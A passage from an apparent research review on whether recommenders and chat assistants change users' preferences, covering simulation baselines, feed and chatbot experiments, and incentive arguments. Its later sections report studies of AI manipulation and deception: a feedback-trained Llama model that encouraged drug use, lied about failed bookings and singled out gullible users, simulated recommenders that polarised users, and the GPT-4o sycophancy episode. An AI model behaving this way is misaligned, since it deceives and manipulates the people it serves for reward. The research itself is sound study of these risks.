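The other measure, the Algorithmic Drift Score, follows random walks through the sequences of items that a user chose. It multiplies the probability that a walk starting from a harmful item ends on a harmful one by the probability that a walk starting from a neutral item does, then subtracts the corresponding product for walks that end on a neutral item. If 60% of walks from harmful items and 30% of walks from neutral ones end on harmful items, the score is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.10. The score is 1 if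 every walk ends on a harmful item and −1 if every walk ends on a neutral one.

The baseline was an "organic" model in which users choose for themselves with imperfect knowledge of the items. Relative to this baseline, the recommender caused more drift when more users had mixed tastes, because these users connected the two extremes. It caused almost no drift when people with neutral, mixed and harmful tastes each made up a third of the population. Lower resistance and higher inertia increased the drift, as the researchers expected. More randomness slightly changed what users consumed but did not change the drift score.

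The users' underlying tastes stayed the same, so the simulation measured a change in consumption. A holdout followed by a common probe would find no induced change in these users, because they would choose the same way once the recommendations stopped.

The published version of *Algorithmic Drift* adds real-world datasets, and Barlacchi and colleagues began with real purchases and listening histories, but in both cases a program generated the later choices. Real starting data make the catalogue and the initial tastes more realistic, but they don't test whether people respond to recommendations as the program assumes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns that such modelling choices critically shape the results. A company with a holdout could test a simulator by using it to predict the result of June's probe before running the probe.

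### How the baseline changes the answer

The news app's six points are induced relative to random articles. Suppose it had run two more holdouts, one with a front page that editors choose for everyone and one with last year's recommender. The same 30% click rate among readers of the ranked feed could then lead to four different conclusions:

| Baseline | Click rate in June under the baseline | Induced change |
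|---|---|---|
| Readers' tastes in January | 40% | −10 points |
| Randomly chosen articles | 36% | −6 points |
| The editors' front page | 33% | −3 points |
| Last year's recommender | 28% | +2 points |

All four figures can be correct. The ranked feed left readers with a weaker taste for long articles than random articles would have, but a stronger one than last year's recommender would have.

Using people's initial preferences as the baseline is simplest, but it attributes every change to the system, including changes caused by age, education or world events. A recommender that kept people's tastes from changing at all would get a perfect score. A user's first recorded preferences may also already reflect years of recommendations. Carroll and colleagues try to use later choices to infer what users preferred before they first used the system. They then predict how those preferences would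 have changed under a random recommender. In their tests, these predictions were generally less accurate than their other estimates.

A random recommender allows for change from outside causes, but it also influences users, in a way that depends on the catalogue. If four fifths of the available items are short videos, about four fifths of its recommendations will be too. By adding thousands of short videos, the news app could weaken the holdout's taste for long articles and make its ranked feed look less influential without altering the feed. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who know all the available content and choose freely from it. Because no company can observe such people, Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as an approximation.

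They measure a shift as the items' value under current preferences minus the items' value under baseline preferences. Their results show how much the baseline matters.

| Policy | Shift from initial preferences | Shift from preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Both baselines rank the three policies in the same order, so the case against unpenalised reinforcement learning does not depend on which one is used. For the penalised policy, however, the two baselines give results with opposite signs. Its items suited users' current preferences less well than their initial ones, but better than the preferences they would have developed under a random recommender.

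The right baseline depends on the decision. Developers choosing between this year's recommender and last year's need last year's as the baseline, even if both have changed people's tastes considerably. A regulator who wants to know what personalisation does to readers would learn more by using the editors' front page as the baseline, because it is the same for everyone.

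## What experiments with people have found

Researchers have varied the order in which people read comics, the posts in their social media feeds and the personality of the chatbot they talk to, then measured what they liked or chose. The experiments lasted from five minutes to six months. Many detected a change, but in most cases people may have tired of something or learned about it rather than acquired a new taste.

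### The same comics in a different order

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, paid online workers to read 50 comics, ten from each of five genres, and rate their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9. One randomly assigned group of 40 read the comics in a cyclic order, with one from each genre in turn. Another group of 38 read them in a blocked order, finishing all ten in one genre before starting the next. The session took less than 30 minutes.

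Many recommendation algorithms assume that a person's average enjoyment of a category stays the same however often it comes up. If so, the two groups should give each genre about the same average rating. The table shows how much higher the average was in the cyclic order.

| Genre | All readers | p-value, all readers | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | 0.025 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
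| Gag | 0.13 | 0.275 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | 0.004 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.694 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Political, liberal | 0.57 | below 0.001 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If order makes no difference, each person would have given the same ratings in either group, so the group labels are arbitrary. Liu and colleagues shuffled the participants between the groups 10,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculated the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. For the conservative political comics, about 40 shuffles did. Because running five tests raises the risk of a false alarm, the researchers applied a correction that lowers the p-value needed to pass. Three genres passed with the overall risk of a false alarm set at 10%. At the more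 usual 5%, only the two political genres would have passed.

Both groups read the same comics and used the same scale, and random assignment made the groups alike on average. A real difference between them therefore cannot come from the comics, the scale or the kind of reader in each group.

Order can still affect ratings in several ways. Reading ten comics of one kind in a row may cause satiation. A political cartoon may also seem duller right after a good joke, and in the blocked order people read the entire last genre when they were most tired. People in the blocked group may also have paid less attention. When asked later whether they had rated a comic at least 5, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 69% in the cyclic group.

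Satiation plausibly explains why light readers' ratings in the two orders moved further apart as the session went on. Heavy readers, who read comics every day, gave every genre higher ratings in the blocked order. They may enjoy settling into a series, or satiate more slowly. Nobody rated the comics again after a rest, so the experiment cannot show whether any change lasted.

The difference between heavy and light readers is less certain than the table suggests. Only 33 heavy readers took part, and each rated all five genres, so a few generous raters in the blocked group could have produced all five negative numbers. The published ranges of participants' total scores suggest that people's average ratings have a standard deviation of about one point. If so, the light readers' average difference of 0.94 is nearly three standard errors from zero, the heavy readers' difference of −0.59 is only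 about 1.5, and the difference of 0.30 for all readers together is about 1.2. By these rough estimates, the evidence looks weaker than the published p-values suggest, especially for heavy readers.

### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Liu and colleagues hid the marker on the rating slider until the participant clicked, so that its starting position would not anchor the answer. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen. Recommenders often display such a number, the predicted rating.

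In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people a system's predicted rating for a television programme, sometimes set artificially high or low, and asked them to rate the programme after watching it. Their ratings moved towards the displayed rating. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not simply repeating the number.

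This result has at least three interpretations. Viewers may have enjoyed the programme more because they expected to. They may have treated the prediction as evidence of quality, which is a change of belief. Or they may have been unsure how many stars matched their enjoyment and used the prediction as a guide, which is measurement change. Asking viewers to choose between two programmes later, with no ratings shown, would help to separate the last possibility from the other two.

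Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, the service predicts 4, and her rating moves a quarter of the way towards the prediction. She gives 3.25, so the recorded error is 0.75 stars instead of 1.

### What people see and what they think

A feed can change what people see without changing their opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users by replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one, limiting reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removing political advertisements. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), these experiments showed that ranking and resharing strongly affected which political content people saw and engaged with.

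Political attitudes did not change along with behaviour. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on polarization and other attitudes as robustly null. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that showing people fewer like-minded sources did not produce the predicted reduction in polarized or extreme attitudes. An analyst with only the platforms' logs would have seen large changes in behaviour and could easily have mistaken them for a change of opinion.

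Experiments with YouTube-style recommendations, published in PNAS in 2025, found that short exposure to a "filter bubble" had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues consider studies on simulated platforms inconclusive because people may behave differently on real ones.

Turning off an algorithm for a few weeks may also reveal little about its effects if it has already influenced people and the influence lasts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points,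 relative to staying on the original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

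Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, at the 5% level, on every outcome except party identification and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and users who followed them kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. The effect may therefore persist partly because the input has changed, since those accounts still supply posts when the algorithm is off. Users who started on the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who started on the algorithmic one. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid the default may be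 unusual in other ways.

The ranking of policy issues is the closest of these outcomes to a preference, but it can also change because people's beliefs change. Someone who sees more posts about crime may conclude that crime is rising and give it a higher priority, just as the diner gave up a dish after a health warning. The survey cannot distinguish this from a change in what people value.

The longest of these feed experiments did find a very small effect on polarization. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. They randomly assigned 2,729 people to keep the platforms' own ranking and the rest to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from 95 outlets of varied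 political leanings.

Polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternatives. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with an ordinary feed about 50.8% of the time.

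An effect this small could be a false positive. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive when nothing has changed. But they specified in advance that they would average over the five alternatives, and a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect of 2.1 points. The alternatives applied only to desktop feeds, and most people read social media mainly on their phones, so changing every feed might have a larger effect.

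Adding news to participants' feeds also changed their exposure without the expected effect on them. News made up as much as 15% of some participants' feeds, but their scores on a test of news knowledge did not rise significantly. Their polarization fell by 0.044 standard deviations.

### Five minutes with a person or an AI

Experiments with chat assistants have found larger changes in what people say they would choose. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of this preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Human and AI partners received the same instructions to be supportive.

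Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that people tend to choose the kind of partner they just talked to, and that this could gradually draw them away from human contact.

The choices people made before the conversation, calculated from the published group sizes, suggest a different emphasis:

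| Assigned partner | People | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. The before-and-after comparison is approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly, but talking to an AI did little to increase the overall share of people who preferred one. Some people who had initially wanted a human came to prefer an AI, while others switched from preferring an AI to preferring a human.

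Learning explains much of this pattern. Before the conversation, the strongest predictors of a person's choice were which partner they expected to be more supportive and which less judgemental. After talking to a human, people rated human partners 1.23 points less judgemental on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed their rating of how supportive humans are. Those who talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgemental than they had expected. If someone has always wanted a kind listener and has now learned more about where to find one, their derived preference has changed but their fundamental preference has not.

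The experiment cannot rule out that participants' tastes changed as well. Participants rated only their assigned partner after the conversation, so the researchers could not compare each person's updated beliefs about AI and human partners. Participants' earlier choices also affected their judgments. Those who had asked for an AI rated its empathy more highly than those who had wanted a human, although an automated assessment found no difference in the empathy of its messages to the two groups.

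The assignment to groups was not perfectly random either, because the software moved participants to the AI group if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes. The researchers also excluded more conversations with humans than with the AI because of technical problems, dropouts or too few messages. They report that the results were similar when they included everyone who had talked to their assigned partner.

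### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Personal topics included what the participant was most grateful for, and non-personal topics included how historical events had shaped technology. The researchers also varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice.

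On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could select more than one answer, so the percentages for AI and humans can add up to more than 100%.

| Topic of conversation | AI, day 1 | AI, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
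| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the bottom row does not show whether ChatGPT caused the 6.5-point rise in the share choosing AI. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell during the trial, but Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that they could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause without a group that did not use a chatbot.

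The comparison between topics is more informative. People who discussed personal matters moved towards AI by 12.8 points more than those who discussed non-personal ones, and people who chose their own topic moved by 10.7 points more. After adjusting for initial preferences, Shi and colleagues estimated that personal conversations roughly tripled the odds of choosing AI (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38). Tripling the odds would raise a 19% chance to about 42%. Personal conversations also significantly reduced the odds of choosing a human, but conversations on a freely chosen topic did not.

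However, the personal group was already 11.4 points more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI on day 1. If each group contained about a third of the participants, random assignment would rarely produce such a gap. Exclusions could have contributed, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the requirements for the final analysis. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap growing to 24.2 points by day 28, because a chance gap would normally shrink. But if people who disliked personal conversations with an AI dropped out of the personal group more often, those who remained may have been unusually open to AI.

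The trial offers better evidence of lasting change than a question asked straight after a five-minute chat, but it does not distinguish a change in people's tastes from learning about ChatGPT. People learn how ChatGPT responds to their problems from daily personal conversations, but not from conversations about technology.

Shi and colleagues also analysed the messages and found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after adjusting for their initial preference and assigned topic. The researchers did not randomly assign how often the chatbot validated feelings. People already warming to the AI may have shared more feelings and so given it more to validate.

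### When wanting and liking separate

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the motivation to seek it out). The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a milder version of this happens with AI that tries to form a relationship with its user.

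The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model, Llama 3.1, warmer and more likely to joke, express emotions and claim personal experiences. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They tested five strengths, from −1 to +1.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the strength of the vector, whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and took a follow-up survey about a month later.

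In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

Wanting, by contrast, increased over the month. The researchers measured it mainly by how sad people felt when each week's conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose more among people using them. At the end of the month, these people also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session trial, the corresponding difference a month later was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

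The falling enjoyment looks like habituation. The greater interest in future companionship is closer to a change of preference, but beliefs changed too. People who used the relationship-seeking versions rated their AI as 14 points more like a friend, and AI in general as seeming 11 points more conscious, than people who used the relationship-avoiding versions did. Someone who comes to see AI as a possible friend may seek its company without any change in what they want from a friend.

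The evidence that wanting and liking separate is also weaker for individuals than for averages. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that relationship-seeking AI adds one such person for every 23 who use it instead of relationship-avoiding AI. But the classification depends only on whether each person's estimated trends go up or down, so a slight decline in enjoyment counts as much as a steep one. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been a response to the trial ending.

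Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future companionship were highest when warmth was at a moderate strength of 0.5, and lower at 1. Relationship-seeking briefly improved people's mood after conversations but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

### From weeks to years

People use feeds and assistants for years, so short trials can miss slow changes. If a taste for AI company followed the same kind of curve as ads blindness at Google and took six months to reach half its final strength, it would have reached only about 10% after 28 days. Stray and colleagues suspect that their experiment captured nearly the full effect, because people usually adjust to changes in a platform within about three months. But political attitudes may change more slowly than scrolling and clicking habits.

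Short trials can also exaggerate lasting effects. The relationship-seeking AI lost most of its advantage in engagement within 20 conversations. The advantage would disappear after about 11 more conversations if the decline stayed linear, but some of it would last for years if the decline levelled off. The trial was too short to determine which is more likely.

Most of the evidence on chat assistants is self-reported. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe whom participants later turned to for support. Kirk and colleagues included one behavioural test, in which people could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI at the end. About 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye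 to relationship-seeking AI than to relationship-avoiding AI. The test therefore only partly supports the survey answers.

Behaviour can also be misleading about preferences. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the altered feeds increased time on X by about 19 seconds a day, while participants overall reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Judging preference by time spent would suggest that people liked the new feeds on X, but the survey results do not support that conclusion.

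The trials also provide little evidence about heavy users. Participants in the OpenAI trial spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Fang and colleagues found that people who used it longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, after adjusting for their initial scores. But people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

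People who already have an AI companion may also respond differently from newcomers. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 such people talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companions. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group and measured perceptions, not preferences. Still, it suggests that years of use can affect how someone responds to the next system. A trial that treats its first day as a neutral starting point would overlook this effect.

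## Why a system may be rewarded for changing preferences, and when that is manipulation

A system can change its users' preferences without anyone planning it. Many systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different outputs and learns to produce those that get a higher score, called the reward. A recommender's reward might be clicks, and a chat assistant's might be thumbs-up ratings. If changing users' preferences raises the reward, training may produce a system that changes them.

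### The incentive argument

The argument has three premises:

1. What a system shows or says affects what people later prefer.
2. Some preferences earn the system more reward than others, for instance because they are easier to satisfy.
3. Training gives earlier outputs credit for later reward.

If all three hold, training can favour outputs that move people towards the more rewarding preferences, even when those outputs get less reward at first. Suppose a reader of the news app clicks on 40% of long articles and 35% of short ones, but after seeing 20 short articles she would click on 60% of them. Over 20 showings, showing her only long articles gets eight clicks on average, and showing her only short ones gets seven. Over 100 showings, long articles get 40 clicks and short ones get 7 + 80 × 0.6 = 55. Training therefore favours short articles if it counts clicks over more than 25 showings.

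In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back after switching. If a system can get more reward per step in the long run after the switch than it ever could without it, then every policy that is optimal over a long enough period causes the switch.

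The evidence for the first premise is mixed. The feed experiments found little or no effect on polarization, but a month of conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's stated interest in companionship with AI. The argument also works if a system changes beliefs, moods or habits rather than preferences, so an incentive to influence users is not always an incentive to change their preferences.

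The second premise holds even for a recommender whose only goal is accuracy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that such a system can become more accurate either by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. It could end up with such users by changing people's interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Driving people away changes the population but doesn't require anyone's preferences to change.

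The third premise depends on how developers train the system. Even if it holds, it follows only that training can favour influence. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if the learner would discover this given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. A recommender might never pursue an incentive because it has too little data or because another strategy performs better.

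Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make a similar distinction. They call user tampering "learnable" if changing users' opinions would raise the expected reward. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

In one simulation, a recommender gave each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned to identify the user's leaning in roughly the first quarter of the session, show mostly articles from the opposing side in the second quarter, and show articles that the now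 more partisan user would click on in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, so it gave them centrist articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, basing it loosely on research about exposure to opposing views. The result therefore shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy, but not that one exists in real feeds. A much simpler policy earned about as much reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then recommending only the source with the best record. The system could have avoided deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward in this setting, yet training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy.

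### Whether short-horizon training removes the incentive

One way to make the third premise false is to train the system to optimize only for the immediate reward. This "myopic" training would not reward the news app for giving up a click now to gain two next month.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic learners really behave this way. In their test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

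| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A learner that maximizes only its current score should therefore defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

The behaviour changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Every learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate collected more reward over time, so selection copied them. Cooperation often became common in large populations.

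Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without the selection process. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, and defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked at least as good as defection.

Companies run a similar selection process when they retrain a recommender, test several versions and keep the one with the best results. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) warns that this cycle might favour long-term influence even if each version optimises only short-term measures. If the news app's developers choose between versions by how many clicks each gets over three months, they bring back the long horizon that myopic training was supposed to remove.

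Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced cooperation in the test but did not work in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders and faster changes in users' interests than ordinary training. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive. As in the polarisation study, the researchers had specified in advance that recommendations change users.

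Myopic training also fails to prevent influence that increases reward immediately. Suppose a sensational headline gets a click 50% of the time instead of 40%, but leaves the reader so disappointed that she clicks on only 20% of later articles. A system that maximizes clicks on one article will use the headline, but one that maximizes clicks over ten articles will not, because the expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.3 clicks with the headline and 4 without it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, according to Carroll and colleagues (2024). No single horizon removes every incentive to influence users, since a longer one takes later losses into account but also rewards influence that works slowly.

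A system with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing the incentive to change preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. They often favour only removing the incentive to change preferences, because a system that preserved preferences would also resist changes that come from good arguments.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

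Even if developers could control every incentive, they would still have to decide which preferences the system should serve when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) analyse this choice with a "dynamic-reward" model. An ordinary reinforcement learning model has a set of situations and actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one function that scores each action. The dynamic-reward model has a separate scoring function for each "cognitive state" the person can be in, which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. The system's actions can move the person between these states.

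In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Showing him a video makes him a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. Bob scores the two actions differently in each state:

| | Show a video | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Believing Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic and the system has ten occasions to act. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

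| Policy | Bob at each moment | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show a video | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never show one | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Real-time reward scores each action by Bob's preferences at that moment. The first video loses 100 points and the next nine earn 100 each, so the best policy turns Bob into a believer. With only two occasions, the best policy would leave him alone, because showing the videos would total 0 points and leaving him alone would total 20. With three, the totals would be 100 and 30, so it would show the videos. Recommenders that maximise total clicks work similarly, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

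Using Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want here only because he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps showing him videos, and if he then loses interest for an unrelated reason, it shows him more to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and so keeps encouraging those patterns. Asking people again later may not help, because they will confirm the preferences the system has locked in.

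Serving a person's initial preferences can even lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two. The third column gives the best policy when Bob starts as a sceptic and has ten occasions left.

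| Objective | Preferences that count | Shows Bob the videos? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Can lock preferences in or make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Gives up on improving them, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
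| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | No | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next action only | No | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Requires someone to choose the correct set |
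| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | No | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could reach. From the accepted policies, it chooses one for which any alternative that is better under one set of preferences is worse under another. Sceptical Bob rates inaction above every other option, so the system has to do nothing.

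Adding up the scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer. A defender of real-time reward needs this assumption to argue that, if the scores are right, becoming a believer is good for Bob overall. Adding up the scores also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. The sceptic could block the videos by scoring the first at −1,000, the believer could respond by scoring each later one at +1,000, and nothing in the model prevents this.

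### Language models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings leads to harmful influence. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs to do so, told others that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

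In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Mixing safety data into training barely reduced the harm. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

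The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent. Each therapy conversation was a single exchange, so the harm did not depend on a long horizon. In that setting, the model went along with a harmful wish the user already had. The closest match to the incentive argument was a setting in which undecided users asked about a risky choice and later gave better ratings if they had gone ahead with it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback was unrealistic.

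A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with users too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

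OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' responses and later called this the wrong decision.

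Users can like a sycophantic reply that serves them badly. In a live study reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 0.38 points higher in quality than other replies, and their stated likelihood of returning was 0.51 points higher. The sycophantic replies also made them 1.06 points surer that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the situation. The higher ratings and likelihood of returning would look like a success in an ordinary product test. The other two results suggest that participants' beliefs and intentions changed, but they don't show that their underlying preferences did.

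Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. In one dataset of human ratings, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But an earlier study found sycophancy in models before any such training, and a later attempt to replicate this with OpenAI's models failed.

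*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among a model's high-scoring answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to one kind of question are sycophantic. Training will make sycophantic answers more common if they make up half of the high-scoring answers, and rarer if they make up only a tenth.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) instead concludes that sycophancy arises mainly earlier in training, when a model learns to predict text and to imitate example answers. It also argues that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers, who choose the training and benefit from extra engagement. Other work also suggests that the examples developers choose play a role. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to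 sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

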